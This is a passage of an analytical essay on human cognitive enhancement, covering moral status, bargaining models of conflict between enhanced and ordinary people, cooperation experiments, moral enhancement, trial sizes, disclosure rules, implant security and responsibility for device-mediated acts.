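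Agar thinks such beings would probably recognise a status higher than that of persons. We already know of three levels: rocks, which have no status; animals that can feel; and persons. Practical reasoning has no upper limit, so he thinks it unlikely that the levels stop with us. He compares his argument, which extrapolates from three cases, with the search for intelligent life on other planets, which extrapolates from one.

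Rocks, sheep and humans are still very few cases to generalize from, and the steps between them look different from the step to a moral status above that of humans. Sheep can feel, which rocks can't, and humans can also justify what they do. Someone who gives better justifications than other people is still using an ability they share. Buchanan made a similar point in a later exchange, arguing that superior beings might deserve more admiration without having a higher status.

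The appeal to mathematicians is weaker still, because they gain nothing if 0.999 recurring equals 1 and can show a doubter the proof in a few lines. Enhanced people who claimed that they counted for more would be judging their own privileges, for reasons that nobody else could check. Agar would defer only to sincere beings, but ordinary people would have no good way to tell whether enhanced people were sincere.

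Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create post-persons. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that they would behave perfectly and harm ordinary people only when morality allowed it, but morality might allow a good deal of harm. Most people accept that a few workers at a nuclear plant may be sacrificed to save a town from disaster, but not that researchers may kill patients to find a cure, however valuable. Agar thinks this protection may depend on persons having the highest moral status. Researchers do experiment on rhesus monkeys, and if the work produces a treatment for Parkinson's disease, any monkeys that need it are the last to get it. Post-persons with diseases of their own might find ordinary humans the ideal research subjects because the two would be so closely related.

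Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, thinks post-persons may well be possible but disputes that creating them must be wrong. People often mistreat monkeys, so how they treat monkeys is a poor guide to how Agar's perfectly moral post-persons would treat ordinary people. Post-persons might owe ordinary people full compensation for any harm. Douglas also imagines an observer who could add people to a world that has only animals. The animals would be worse off, but it isn't clear that adding people would be wrong, since many of those people would have rich lives. The same might be true of adding post-persons, and ordinary people who became post-persons would also benefit.

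Even if Douglas is right, ordinary people would have little reason to be reassured. A harm is still a harm when someone else's flourishing outweighs it. People chosen for a lethal experiment would fight back, probably with their friends' help, whether or not a philosopher could justify the experiment. The likelihood of conflict therefore depends less on whether enhanced people really would count for more than on whether they came to believe it, and whether others thought they believed it.

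### Why people fight when they could make a deal

War destroys lives and property, so two sides who both knew how a war would turn out could in principle agree to a similar result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why they so often fail to. Suppose groups A and B are disputing something worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever won. War is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to A and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to B. Any split that gives A between 60 and 80 is therefore at least as good for both as fighting.

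One reason bargaining can fail is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to exaggerate that strength. Augmentation could make this worse because observers can't count a rival's insights the way they can count its tanks by satellite.

Suppose A and B are in a dispute over something worth 100, and a war would cost each side 10. B claims to have an enhancement that cuts A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.2. If the claim is true, B can expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war and won't offer A more than 30. But B would also have reason to make this claim if it were bluffing, and A thinks the claim is as likely to be false as true. A therefore puts its chance of winning at 0.45, the average of 0.7 and 0.2, and values a war at 0.45 × 100 − 10 = 35. It rejects the offer of 30, and if B was telling the truth, the two sides fight a war that A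 would have avoided had it known. Better forecasts of what augmented people can do would help a great deal in preventing such wars.

They would help much less with the other main reason, the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later be strong enough to break it. Fearon uses it to explain preventive wars. Robert Powell, another political scientist, gives it a larger role in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even when both sides know everything relevant.

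Suppose A and B now divide 100 in each of two periods. B makes an offer each time, and A can accept it or fight. A war still takes 10 from each side, and the winner of a first-period war gets everything in both periods. A would win a first-period war with probability 0.7. B will then be enhanced, and A's chance of winning will fall to 0.2.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, a war in the second period would bring it only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so B will offer 10 and A will have to take it. Even if B gives A the entire 100 in the first period, A ends up with only 110, so it attacks.

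This is bad for B too, which can expect only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 from the war. Both would do better if B gave A 100 now and 40 later, leaving A with 140 and B with 60. B might sincerely promise to do this. But once B is enhanced, it can give A only 10 instead of 40 and A can't do anything about it, so A has no reason to believe the promise.

The result depends on how far A's chance will fall.

| A's later chance of winning | What A will get later | What B must offer now to match A's 130 | Result |
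|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 80 | Peace is possible |
| 0.5 | 40 | 90 | Peace is possible |
| 0.4 | 30 | 100 | Peace is just possible |
| 0.3 | 20 | 110, which is more than there is | A attacks |
| 0.2 | 10 | 120, which is more than there is | A attacks |

If A's later chance is *q*, waiting can bring A at most 100 + (100*q* − 10), which is less than 130 only when *q* is below 0.4. A smaller enhancement still leaves A worse off later, but B can compensate A in advance. With a later chance of 0.6, for example, waiting could give A as much as 150.

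Increasing the losses from war might not be enough to prevent it. A would still attack if each side lost 30 by fighting instead of 10, because it could expect 110 from war and at most 100 from waiting.

In this example, A attacks because it knows exactly how strong B will be and what B will offer. If B could keep the enhancement secret, A would accept the first offer and find out too late. This is a problem for anyone hoping to prevent conflict by keeping augmented people predictable, because an accurate forecast of a rival's future strength can itself be a reason to fight. The example also gives some support to Annas and colleagues' scenario in which ordinary people strike first. Expecting to soon be too weak to protect themselves would be reason enough, even if they didn't hate augmented people or regard them as another species.

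Predictability does matter if A is unsure whether B will go ahead with the enhancement. A expects 60 in the second period without the enhancement and 10 with it. If A thinks the enhancement is more than 60% likely, its expected payoff for that period falls below 30, so it attacks. The attack would be needless if B had already dropped the idea, so B would have had a strong reason to prove that it had.

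B also has a selfish reason to accept a limit. In every case in the table where peace is possible, A gets a total of 130 and B gets 70, because A makes B give up more at the start to make up for the strength B will have later. An enhancement that cut A's chance to 0.4 would leave B with 70, while one that cut it to 0.2 would start a war and leave B with 50. But the limit would work only if A could check that B was obeying it.

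The example assumes that A and B each act as a single group, which fits rival countries better than neighbours. Inside a country, the first move might be a ban or a heavy tax on enhanced people. Courts and police would also make violence less likely.

A two-period model also can't settle what would happen if power shifted in many small steps. If A's chance fell from 0.7 to 0.2 in steps of 0.05, A might accept each step because the loss was small, or foresee the total loss and attack early. Powell's emphasis on large, rapid shifts suggests that slow change is safer. Embryo selection takes a generation to have any effect, which gives people time to renegotiate, whereas a software update to an assistant or an implant could change the balance overnight.

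### Whether cleverer people cooperate more

So far, B has used its greater ability only to bargain harder. But intelligence might also help people see what they gain from getting along, and some good experiments suggest that it does.

Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with the same partner. Each player earned 48 points per round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. The researchers had tested everyone's reasoning with a standard visual puzzle test and put high scorers and low scorers in separate groups.

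Groups of high scorers and groups of low scorers began by cooperating at similar rates. Over time, cooperation rose towards the maximum among the high scorers but stayed far lower among the low scorers. The gap grew gradually from small differences in how people responded to a partner who had just cooperated.

The high scorers had worked out that cooperating earns more over a whole match. Defecting against a cooperator gains only 2 points in that round. If their partner never cooperates again after a defection, someone who keeps cooperating can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points over a match, while someone who defects from the start can expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round, the difference between the groups disappeared. In coordination games, where nobody had to give up an immediate gain to protect a future one, intelligence made much less difference.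 So the high scorers seem to have cooperated because they were better at noticing when it earned them more points, not because they were nicer.

A later paper by the same team, *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), is more relevant here because it also tested groups that mixed high and low scorers. Cooperation and earnings were higher in mixed groups than in separate ones, and low scorers gained more than high scorers lost. But high scorers were less forgiving with low scorers than with each other. The researchers attributed this to mistakes. Players with poorer working memory more often fail to carry out their chosen strategy, and forgiving every mistake reduces their partners' earnings.

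These results are mostly encouraging for enhanced and unenhanced people living together, because the weaker side did better in mixed groups and the stronger side lost little. The reduced forgiveness is more worrying. An enhanced person might treat an honest misunderstanding as a breach of contract, because ordinary people misunderstand things so often.

In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (2016), David Gill and Victoria Prowse tested how well people anticipate one another. They put 780 students into groups of three to play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every student chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70% of the group's average won a prize. A student who expects the others to choose at random should expect an average of about 50 and choose about 35. A student who expects the others to reason this way should choose about 25,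 and repeating the reasoning leads to zero. The students had taken a reasoning test beforehand, and they knew whether their opponents had scored high or low.

Students with higher scores reasoned further ahead and won more money. They also reasoned further against able opponents, while students with lower scores didn't adjust to their opponents. This is a modest version of the advantage that augmented people might have in negotiations. The prize in each round was fixed, so the better players won at others' expense. Greater ability helped people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and beat others in this game because each game rewarded those behaviors.

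There are good reasons not to extend these results to very large gaps. The players were mostly students, and their scores covered only part of the normal range. Nobody has tested a gap of 50 IQ points, let alone the seven standard deviations that Benson-Tilsen hopes for. The rules also gave every player the same moves and payoffs. A low scorer could punish a cheat as severely as a high scorer could, and nobody could change the rules, leave with the money or get rid of the other player.

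In real life, a wide enough capability gap could remove that equality. Cooperation in the repeated game lasts because each player can punish the other for cheating. A group that others could no longer punish would be in B's position after the enhancement, and its intelligence would help it see that it no longer had to cooperate. It might keep cooperating anyway, out of decency or habit. But these experiments give little evidence about that, because they found that intelligent people cooperate when it is in their interest.

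### Who gets it first

If everybody got the same enhancement at the same time, A's later chance of winning would stay at 0.7 and it would have no reason to attack. Conflict over a shift in power therefore depends heavily on who gets the enhancement and how soon.

Benson-Tilsen makes a case for wide access in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He says societies usually restrain people who behave badly because a strong moral majority opposes them. If only a few people can use a powerful technology, a minority who already reject the majority's standards might capture it and escape restraint, or the few who have it might start to behave worse. If everyone can use it, the majority also get better at solving problems, including how to deal with abusers. He says this works only if enhancement is widely available.

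Wide access to augmentation works better against some abuses than others. A million clever auditors should have a good chance of catching a clever fraudster. They may be much less useful against one person who can do irreversible damage before anybody notices, since wide access would make that person cleverer too.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) says that transhumanists, who want people to be free to go beyond present human limits, favour making enhancement technologies widely available and giving individuals broad discretion over which to use. But some people would refuse, so there would still be an unenhanced minority however cheap enhancement became. Wikler's argument for taking over unenhanced people's decisions would apply to those who refused as much as to those who couldn't afford it.

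In 2002, Annas and colleagues called equal access to genetic improvement "pie in the sky". They wrote that fewer than a tenth of the world's people had modern medical care and that more than 40 million Americans had no health insurance. They refused even to discuss equal access to genetic improvement until everyone had access to existing medicine. The philosopher Peter Singer is more open to the idea, according to Bostrom and Savulescu's summary of his chapter. A government could offer genetic selection to everybody, or only to the worst off, though whether any would do so depends on politics.

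Singer also separates benefits that help everyone from benefits that only move people up a ranking. If every child grew six inches taller, nobody would gain an advantage, and the world would need more food and bigger cars. Some benefits of intelligence, such as winning a place at a particular university, also depend on outranking other people. Others, such as finding a cure for a disease, help unenhanced people too. Ordinary people would have more reason to tolerate an enhanced minority that mostly found cures than one that mostly took the best jobs.

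The rich would probably get the expensive forms first. Parents who want embryo testing also have to pay for IVF, and brain surgery would cost far more than a subscription to an AI assistant. A short delay might do no harm, since early buyers often help to bring the price down for everyone else, as they did with phones. But unlike a phone, an enhancement that made its first users much better at law, finance and politics could help them keep it from other people, by writing the safety rules or buying the clinics. A promise to share it later would then have the same weakness as B's promise to pay 40. People still waiting would have good reason to ask for access, or for some power over those who already had it, before the gap became too wide for them to insist.

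## What must be shown before anyone is enhanced

Regulators can most easily set conditions on an enhancement before anyone has it, because afterwards they may have to argue with people much cleverer than they are. Philosophers have suggested improving people's morals first, choosing the first users carefully, and asking why evolution has not already made the change. Medical regulators would also want trials, which are much better at finding common problems than rare ones.

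### Moral enhancement first

Moral enhancement is an intervention meant to improve a person's motives or moral judgement rather than their intelligence. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that anyone who pursues cognitive enhancement urgently needs to pursue moral enhancement too. They reasoned that a few people among billions are bound to want to destroy everyone else, and that cognitive enhancement would help more of them make nuclear or biological weapons without changing their motives.

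Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 million wants to cause a catastrophe, or 80 people in a world of eight billion. If one person in 10,000 is able to cause one, and ability is unrelated to motive, the expected number of people with both is 0.008. If enhancement gives the ability to one person in 100, that number rises to 0.8. To bring it back to 0.008, moral enhancement would have to change the minds of 99 out of every 100 people who wanted the catastrophe. Making the average person a little kinder wouldn't help unless it also changed these people, and they would be the least likely to volunteer.

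Persson and Savulescu had in mind treatments such as drugs that increase altruism and empathy, and they admitted that making them strong enough would take major scientific advances. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese (2022) still described safe and effective moral enhancement as a future possibility, though they saw promise in research on drugs that affect moral decisions. On that evidence, requiring moral enhancement first would in effect ban cognitive enhancement until the research succeeds.

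Kinder people might not be more predictable either. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) imagine a drug that increases compassion. They suggest that evolution may have limited compassion because very compassionate people can't threaten retaliation convincingly and tend to spare enemies who later come back. These effects might be good for society now. But a very compassionate builder might leave a homeowner's roof half finished to help a family whose house has flooded. A stronger sense of justice, which Persson and Savulescu also want, might bring him back to finish the job.

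In *Moral enhancement and freedom*, the philosopher John Harris doubts that genetic, chemical or surgical methods can reliably make people more moral. He has more faith in education, upbringing and other traditional ways of teaching people to behave. He thinks moral progress requires both reasoning and the freedom to do wrong. Benson-Tilsen similarly argues that good judgement is a difficult mental task and that even values depend on understanding, so brainpower should help with both. But people often know what they ought to do and don't do it, and a fraudster who understood his victims better might use that understanding to deceive them.

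*Enharrisment*, a reply to Harris, argues that moral enhancement need not take away anyone's freedom. It distinguishes moral enhancement from the God Machine, an imaginary device that would intervene whenever someone was about to do something gravely wrong. The God Machine would undermine freedom, but the paper argues that using it might still be justified, since freedom has to be balanced against other values such as well-being. The machine would also make people far more predictable than kindness could, at least as long as everyone knew its rules. But whoever set those rules would have more power over others than any government has now.

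In ordinary dealings, it hardly matters whether a builder finishes the job because he is good or because he fears a lawsuit. Moral enhancement in the strict sense aims only to make him good, and it would matter most if the capability gap grew so wide that he no longer feared lawsuits.

The Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to* (2014) raises the problem that if people are as morally flawed as Persson and Savulescu believe, any enhancement programme people design will have the same flaws, yet it would be hasty to start enhancing people with no principles in place. The same objection would count against criminal codes, which flawed people also write and which do some good. People can guard against their own flaws, as a drinker does by locking the cabinet while sober. But the worry is serious where a government might decide that being moral means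 being obedient.

Gordon and Ragonese identify another circular problem. Moral enhancement needs scientific breakthroughs, which cognitively enhanced scientists might make sooner. Delaying cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is ready could therefore delay both, along with the cures for diseases that concern Harris. They propose two stages. At first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would get cognitive enhancement. Once they had developed safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone who accepted it first could have cognitive enhancement too.

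The second stage of this plan deals with people who would never volunteer by denying them the dangerous abilities. But it works only if the moral enhancement lasts at least as long as the cognitive one. If the moral enhancement is a daily pill and the cognitive one is an implant, someone could take the pill for a month, get the implant and then stop taking the pill. Gordon and Ragonese also concede that an enhancement developed for a few researchers might leak to the public, and they discuss the philosopher Robert Sparrow's worry that morally enhanced people would end up with more than their share of political power.

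*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that a person needs certain moral goods to flourish intellectually, so anyone who aims at cognitive enhancement is partly aiming at moral enhancement too. That may be true of flourishing in the philosophical sense, but a better memory would be as useful for harming people as for helping them.

### Choosing whom to enhance, and how fast

Yudkowsky and Soares would start with people who are already visibly altruistic and enhance them slowly, but the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't explain how to verify the altruism.

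One way to assess candidates is to watch how they behave when generosity means giving something up. A single test would mislead the selectors. In the money games that Park and colleagues ran, the same people's choices two weeks apart had a correlation of only 0.44. If a generosity test were no more consistent, someone who scored two standard deviations above average would be expected to score only about 0.9 above it the next time. Repeating the test would make the results more reliable. If the errors in each test were unrelated, the average of ten tests would have a correlation of about 0.89 with the average of another ten. But the tests would still only measure how people behave when they know they are being tested, and a candidate who badly wants to be enhanced can act generously in every test.

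Better evidence would come from what candidates did before the programme existed. If a woman had already given away a fifth of her salary for fifteen years, or donated a kidney to a stranger, she can't have done it to impress the selectors. This would work best for the first intake, since ambitious people would start building such records once they heard what the selectors wanted. Dai's argument about unfamiliar conditions would still apply even if the record were honest.

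Altruism may not be quite the right trait to look for, either. Wikler's guardians take away other people's rights out of kindness, and a sincerely altruistic genius might decide that the world would be better off under her control. Selectors worried about a power grab might do better to look for people who have accepted decisions they thought were wrong, or who have handed over an organisation they founded when its rules required it.

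Gordon and Ragonese set their selectors an easier task, using psychological screening only to exclude deeply dangerous people rather than everyone with moral flaws. Psychologists would choose the measures. How well this works depends on how many people the programme needs. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. These figures are invented, and no known test is this good at predicting what enhanced people would do.

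Among 10,000 candidates, the test would miss one of the ten dangerous people and wrongly reject about 500 others. A team of 20 drawn from those who passed would have about a 0.2% chance of including a dangerous person, compared with 2% without the test. The 500 would be disappointed, but the programme could easily fill the team without them. If a million people wanted the enhancement, the same test would let through about 100 dangerous people and reject 50,000 harmless ones, who might well take legal action. Screening therefore suits a small team much better than a product on general sale.

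Genetic enhancement makes selection harder still. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their team as genetically engineered, but an embryo has no record of altruism. Selectors could choose altruistic parents and hope the children take after them, or they could edit the genes of altruistic adults, though Benson-Tilsen expects editing adults to raise intelligence less.

Going slowly is also easier with adults. A surgeon could fit an adjustable implant, and its operators could raise the setting a little each year while friends and colleagues got used to the change. Rivals would also have less reason to attack early if power shifted in small steps. A genetic change reaches a child all at once, so going slowly would mean giving each generation slightly more than the last. If a programme added 10 IQ points at a time and waited 20 years after each step to see how the children turned out, it would take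 a century to reach 50 points.

### Why evolution has not already done it

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) offers a test that regulators could apply before anyone builds a device. Like Algernon's law, it starts with the question of why evolution has not already made the change. The question matters because evolution has produced organs far more complicated than anything engineers can design, and people who alter a complicated machine without understanding it usually make it worse. But Bostrom and Sandberg think the question has a good answer for some enhancements.

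One possible answer is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in a newborn. When food was scarce, a hungrier brain could have been fatal, but now it might only mean eating more. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head, and caesarean sections have partly removed that limit. An enhancement that made the brain keep growing a little longer or use more energy would therefore pass this part of the test.

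Another answer is that people want things other than reproductive success, which is what evolution selects for. Contraception greatly reduces reproductive success, but many people are glad to have it. Evolution also could not produce some traits, such as a radio transmitter in an animal's body, however useful they might have been.

The case for stimulants is weaker. Caffeine and the drug modafinil keep people awake, but sleep has functions besides saving energy that scientists don't understand well, so there may be a good reason why people haven't evolved to need less of it. If sleep only saved energy, there would be little reason to worry about getting less.

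If nobody can explain why evolution didn't already provide an enhancement, Bostrom and colleagues advise expecting a hidden drawback, which might appear only after many years or be too subtle for anyone to trace back to the enhancement. They mention "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories but which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. A memory implant could have a similar drawback. Even though evolution couldn't produce electrodes, the implant's maker would still have to explain why the brain doesn't already store more memories, if a small change in its own chemistry could have made that possible.

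Evolution is a poor guide to what would be good for people other than the user, though. Someone who could deceive everyone around them might have left plenty of descendants, so an enhancement with no hidden harm to its user could still make that person dangerous to others. Finding a good answer doesn't prove that an enhancement is safe, either. Bostrom and colleagues say the test should supplement clinical trials, not replace them.

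Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to guard against the opposite mistake, preferring things as they are merely because they are familiar. Under the test, people who object to both raising and lowering intelligence have to explain why the present level is the best. Benson-Tilsen applied the test to the risk from AI. He calls his version a three-line proof, then adds that it isn't really a proof.

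One possible explanation for why the present level of intelligence would be ideal is that evolution settled on it, but evolution would have favored the level that was best for having descendants on the savannah. Objectors who worry about predictability have a better reply, because they fear a wide capability gap rather than a higher level. They could accept a world in which everyone was 50 IQ points cleverer. Lowering half the population by 50 points would create the same gap as raising half, so they can reject both changes without claiming that the present level is ideal. But their argument suggests that they should object less to an enhancement that reaches everyone together.

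### What a trial can show

Suppose 300 people receive an implant and none shows a serious change in conduct. If the true rate of such changes were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 people would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence, the trial therefore rules out rates above 1%, but the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 people in a million users.

Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* people take part and nobody is affected, the highest plausible rate is about 3 divided by *n*.

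| People in the trial, none affected | Highest plausible rate | People affected among a million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 thus takes about 30,000 people if there are no cases, and about 47,000 if there is one. Neuralink's implant is not an enhancement, but even if it were, its 30 or so participants would put it in the top row.

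In practice it would be harder, because people's conduct also changes without implants. They get divorced, start drinking or fall out with their business partners. Suppose 2% of ordinary people show a serious change within a year. Researchers would need about 1,100 people with the implant and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the implant had doubled the rate to 4%. For the same chance of detecting a rise to 2.1%, they would need roughly 315,000 in each group. Even that rise is one extra person in 1,000, ten times the rate the trial of 30,000 was meant to exclude.

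Small trials are much better at detecting changes in common behaviour than in rare behaviour. Suppose researchers record how many of 20 agreements each person keeps, and that people's rates typically differ by about 20 percentage points. Comparing 300 users with 300 other people would then give an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of five points. A trial this size could therefore show whether an implant makes its users less reliable in general, but it couldn't rule out that the implant makes one user in 1,000 dangerous.

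All these calculations treat each participant as a separate test. If 30,000 people use the same software, one bad update could change them all at once, and their years of good behavior before it would be very little evidence of how they would behave afterward. Regulators would need to test each important update as if it were a new product, and companies that release updates every few weeks would strongly object.

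A trial also can't show what happens when enhancement becomes common. Landlords won't start writing 300-clause leases because three hundred people have excellent memories, but they might if 30 million do. Researchers could offer the implant to half the adults in a small town and watch how everyone got on. But the other half would be part of the experiment too, and some of them would probably object.

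Inherited changes would need the longest trials, because a child's intelligence and temperament take about two decades to develop fully, and any effect on how they raise their own children would take longer to appear. The child can't consent to the trial or leave it. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists the lack of consent as a problem, and suggests that the same engineering could also make the child exceptionally healthy and sane. The child might later be glad of the decision, but would still not have consented to it.

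### Whether an enhancement can be undone

Stopping a trial protects the participants only if they can go back to how they were. Someone who has let an AI assistant make their decisions for ten years can close it, but may have forgotten how to make them alone. A doctor can switch off an implant that stimulates the brain, and a surgeon may be able to remove it, but the brain may have adapted to the device and the second operation carries risks. The user will also still know whatever they learned while the implant was on.

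A child from a selected or edited embryo can't reverse the enhancement, and may pass the altered genes on. An emulation's operators can reverse its enhancement by restoring last year's copy, but if the emulation is a person, this would erase a year of that person's life and perhaps kill them.

Users may also refuse to have an enhancement reversed. A man whose implant has made him reckless may feel better than ever and not notice the change, just as some patients in the deep brain stimulation studies missed changes that their families saw. Trial organisers could ask him to agree beforehand to let them switch the implant off in certain circumstances. But he might later argue, perhaps correctly, that he now understands the matter better than when he signed. Every enhanced person could make that argument, so accepting it would make such agreements worthless.

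### An illustration: a memory implant

The following programme is hypothetical. It involves an implant that stimulates the brain to improve memory, and its numbers and durations only illustrate how the conditions could fit together.

| Stage | What researchers measure | Who decides whether to continue | What stops the programme | Whether it is reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 3 years | Memory, pain, fear and behaviour towards other animals | The medical regulator | A change in behaviour that nobody can explain | Mostly; surgeons remove the device and examine the brain |
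| 15 patients with severe memory loss, 2 years | Injuries, memory, and conduct as patients and relatives separately describe it | The medical regulator and an ethics committee | A serious injury, or relatives reporting a marked change that the patient denies | Partly; doctors can switch the device off, but removing it takes another operation |
| 600 patients, half with the device off for the first year, 3 years | Agreements kept, willingness to wait for a larger reward, and how well observers forecast both | The medical regulator, with statisticians whom the maker does not pay | Users keeping clearly fewer agreements than the comparison group | Partly; researchers check whether conduct recovers with the device off |
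| 300 healthy adults with the implant and 300 without, 5 years, with a slightly higher setting each year | The same, and whether other people can tell when users are mistaken or lying | A public body on which unenhanced people hold most of the seats | The same, or users refusing a yearly month with the device off | Partly; users keep what they have learned |
| 30,000 healthy adults in several towns, 10 years | Whether users' failures coincide, and how their neighbours' jobs, leases and disputes change | The legislature | Many users failing at once, or neighbours becoming clearly worse off | For each user, partly; for the towns, only slowly |

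Patients come first because they have the most to gain from a risky operation. But their results would only partly apply to healthy people, since a patient who starts keeping appointments again may just be remembering them. So the first direct evidence about enhancement would come at the fourth stage, after eight years.

Switching the device off for one month each year would show whether any change in conduct stopped with the current or had become permanent. While there were still only 300 users, it would also show whether they were willing to give up the implant. The public body would need the power to stop the programme even if the maker and the volunteers objected, because the volunteers might by then be very good at arguing for it to continue.

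Even the fifth stage might miss a harm that affected one user in 10,000, so someone would have to keep monitoring users after the implant went on sale. The five stages would take 23 years. That might be acceptable during a long halt in AI development, but it would be too slow for anyone who wanted the implant in order to keep pace with AI.

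## Monitoring augmented people and protecting mental privacy

Monitoring people after an enhancement goes on sale could range from asking them to declare it to reading their brains. A homeowner who could read her builder's thoughts would know whether he meant to finish the job, but few people would want their own thoughts read. Milder measures would tell her less, but most would leave his thoughts private.

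### Disclosing an augmentation

A disclosure rule would require augmented people to tell those they deal with about their augmentation. It would help most when an observer's expectations of someone are outdated. In the earlier example, a homeowner still expected her builder to cooperate as often as he had before his augmentation. If he had told her about it, and she had known how it usually affects people, she could have corrected her forecast at once. She could then have asked for a guarantee before paying the deposit, though he would have been no more reliable.

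To be useful, a notice that someone has an implant would also need to say what the device changes, when its software last changed and who else can adjust it.

Disclosure rules would mostly burden honest people, because dishonest people could keep quiet. A man whose implant treats depression might have to reveal his illness to every customer, and some would go elsewhere. If a government required disclosure only for large contracts and public offices, he could keep his illness private most of the time. Genetic selection leaves no visible sign, and people may not even know that their parents chose them as embryos.

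If everyone who used an AI assistant had to disclose it, the rule would soon cover nearly everybody, and observers would learn nothing from the disclosures. The technology analyst R. Ray Wang (2026) expects that societies will have to decide what "baseline human capability" is. But officials would have to test the whole population to enforce disclosure above a baseline, and someone born with an exceptional memory would have to declare it too.

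### Securing devices and controlling updates

A builder could be honest about his implant and still become unpredictable because a stranger had hacked it. In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) list possible results of such an attack, including unwanted movement, unwanted brain stimulation, and synthesised speech with words added or left out. A homeowner might hear her builder agree to a price he never meant to offer. They think remote attacks are more likely than physical ones because the device is inside the body. An attacker might also fool the decoding software by changing something in the user's surroundings.

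Schroder and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which none of seven leading devices, including Neuralink's, encrypted its data. Makers may have improved their devices since. Schroder's team wants regulators to require encryption, strong checks on who can change the software, as few network connections as possible, and a way to update the device without surgery. Encryption mainly protects information, and *Ethics of brain-computer interface in mental healthcare* uses "neuro-security" for the wider task of protecting the brain itself.

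Implanted devices of this class typically last 10 to 30 years, so one that nobody could update might carry a dangerous flaw for decades. But a maker that could update its devices at will could change a million people overnight.

A regulator could require makers to release updates in stages. Suppose 10,000 volunteers receive an update a month before the other 990,000 users, and it causes a serious change of conduct in one person in 1,000. About ten volunteers would change because of the update. If 2% of people change this way each year for ordinary reasons, about 17 more volunteers would change that month anyway. Investigators would see about 27 cases instead of the expected 17, which is enough to justify a pause but not to prove that the update was responsible. Releasing the update to everyone at once would have caused the change in about 1,000 people.

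The delay would be dangerous if the update fixed a flaw that criminals were already exploiting. A regulator could let urgent security fixes through and hold back changes to how the device stimulates the brain, but someone would have to inspect the code to stop makers from passing off stimulation changes as security fixes. Users might also break into their own implants to get more enhancement from them.

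These controls could reach implants, brain links, emulations and AI assistants. They are no use for genetic selection, which has no software to secure.

### Logging what a device does to the brain

Suppose a builder signs a ruinous contract on Tuesday and later blames his brain implant. A log of the stimulation he received would show how much current the device delivered, what software it was running and who last changed the settings. His excuse would be much more plausible if someone had doubled the current on Monday than if nothing had changed for two years. A log can help distinguish changed motives and outside influence from an ordinary change of mind, but it can't help people follow the reasoning of someone much cleverer than they are.

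Adaptive stimulators adjust their current to the patient's brain signals, so even a log that recorded only the current, not the signals, would reveal something about the patient's mental state. One solution would be to seal the log until a court needed it. Makers or users might alter it, but that would be harder if the device signed each entry cryptographically and sent a copy to an independent body. Even so, an intruder who controlled the device could make it record false entries from the start.

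Neuralink's and NEO's implants only read signals, so this kind of log would be empty for them, and genetic selection involves no device that could keep one. An AI assistant can record all the advice it gives, but that record would be close to a diary for someone who asks it about everything.

### Who is responsible for the act

Even with a perfect log, it may be unclear who is to blame. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, note that a recording might trace a harmful command to the user's brain, but the command could have come from an automatic thought that the user could barely control. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* applies two conditions from the philosopher Alfred Mele: an act is intentional only if it matches the person's intention and the person guided it as it was carried out. If a builder idly pictures himself insulting a customer and his implant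 sends the insult, the words may be his, but he didn't decide to send them and had no chance to stop them.

Criminal law usually requires a physical act as well as a guilty mind. *An Anticipatory Approach to Ethico-Legal Implications of Future Neurotechnology* raises the question of how this applies to a completely paralysed person who does something through a device. A legislature could resolve this fairly easily by counting a deliberate command to the device as an act. It is much harder to decide how far a person controlled what they and a device did together.

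People disagree about who is responsible for an unwanted action partly because they compare the device to different things. Burwell, Sample and Racine (2017) report in *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* that some writers liken the user to the driver of a car or the owner of a dog, while others treat the action as a flaw in the device. They also discuss a survey in which most BCI researchers held users responsible. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2021) describes a German survey with strong support for the same view, but adds that users tend to deny responsibility for actions that fail or do harm. This is a practical problem for everyone else, because a user who expects to blame the implant has less reason to be careful with it.

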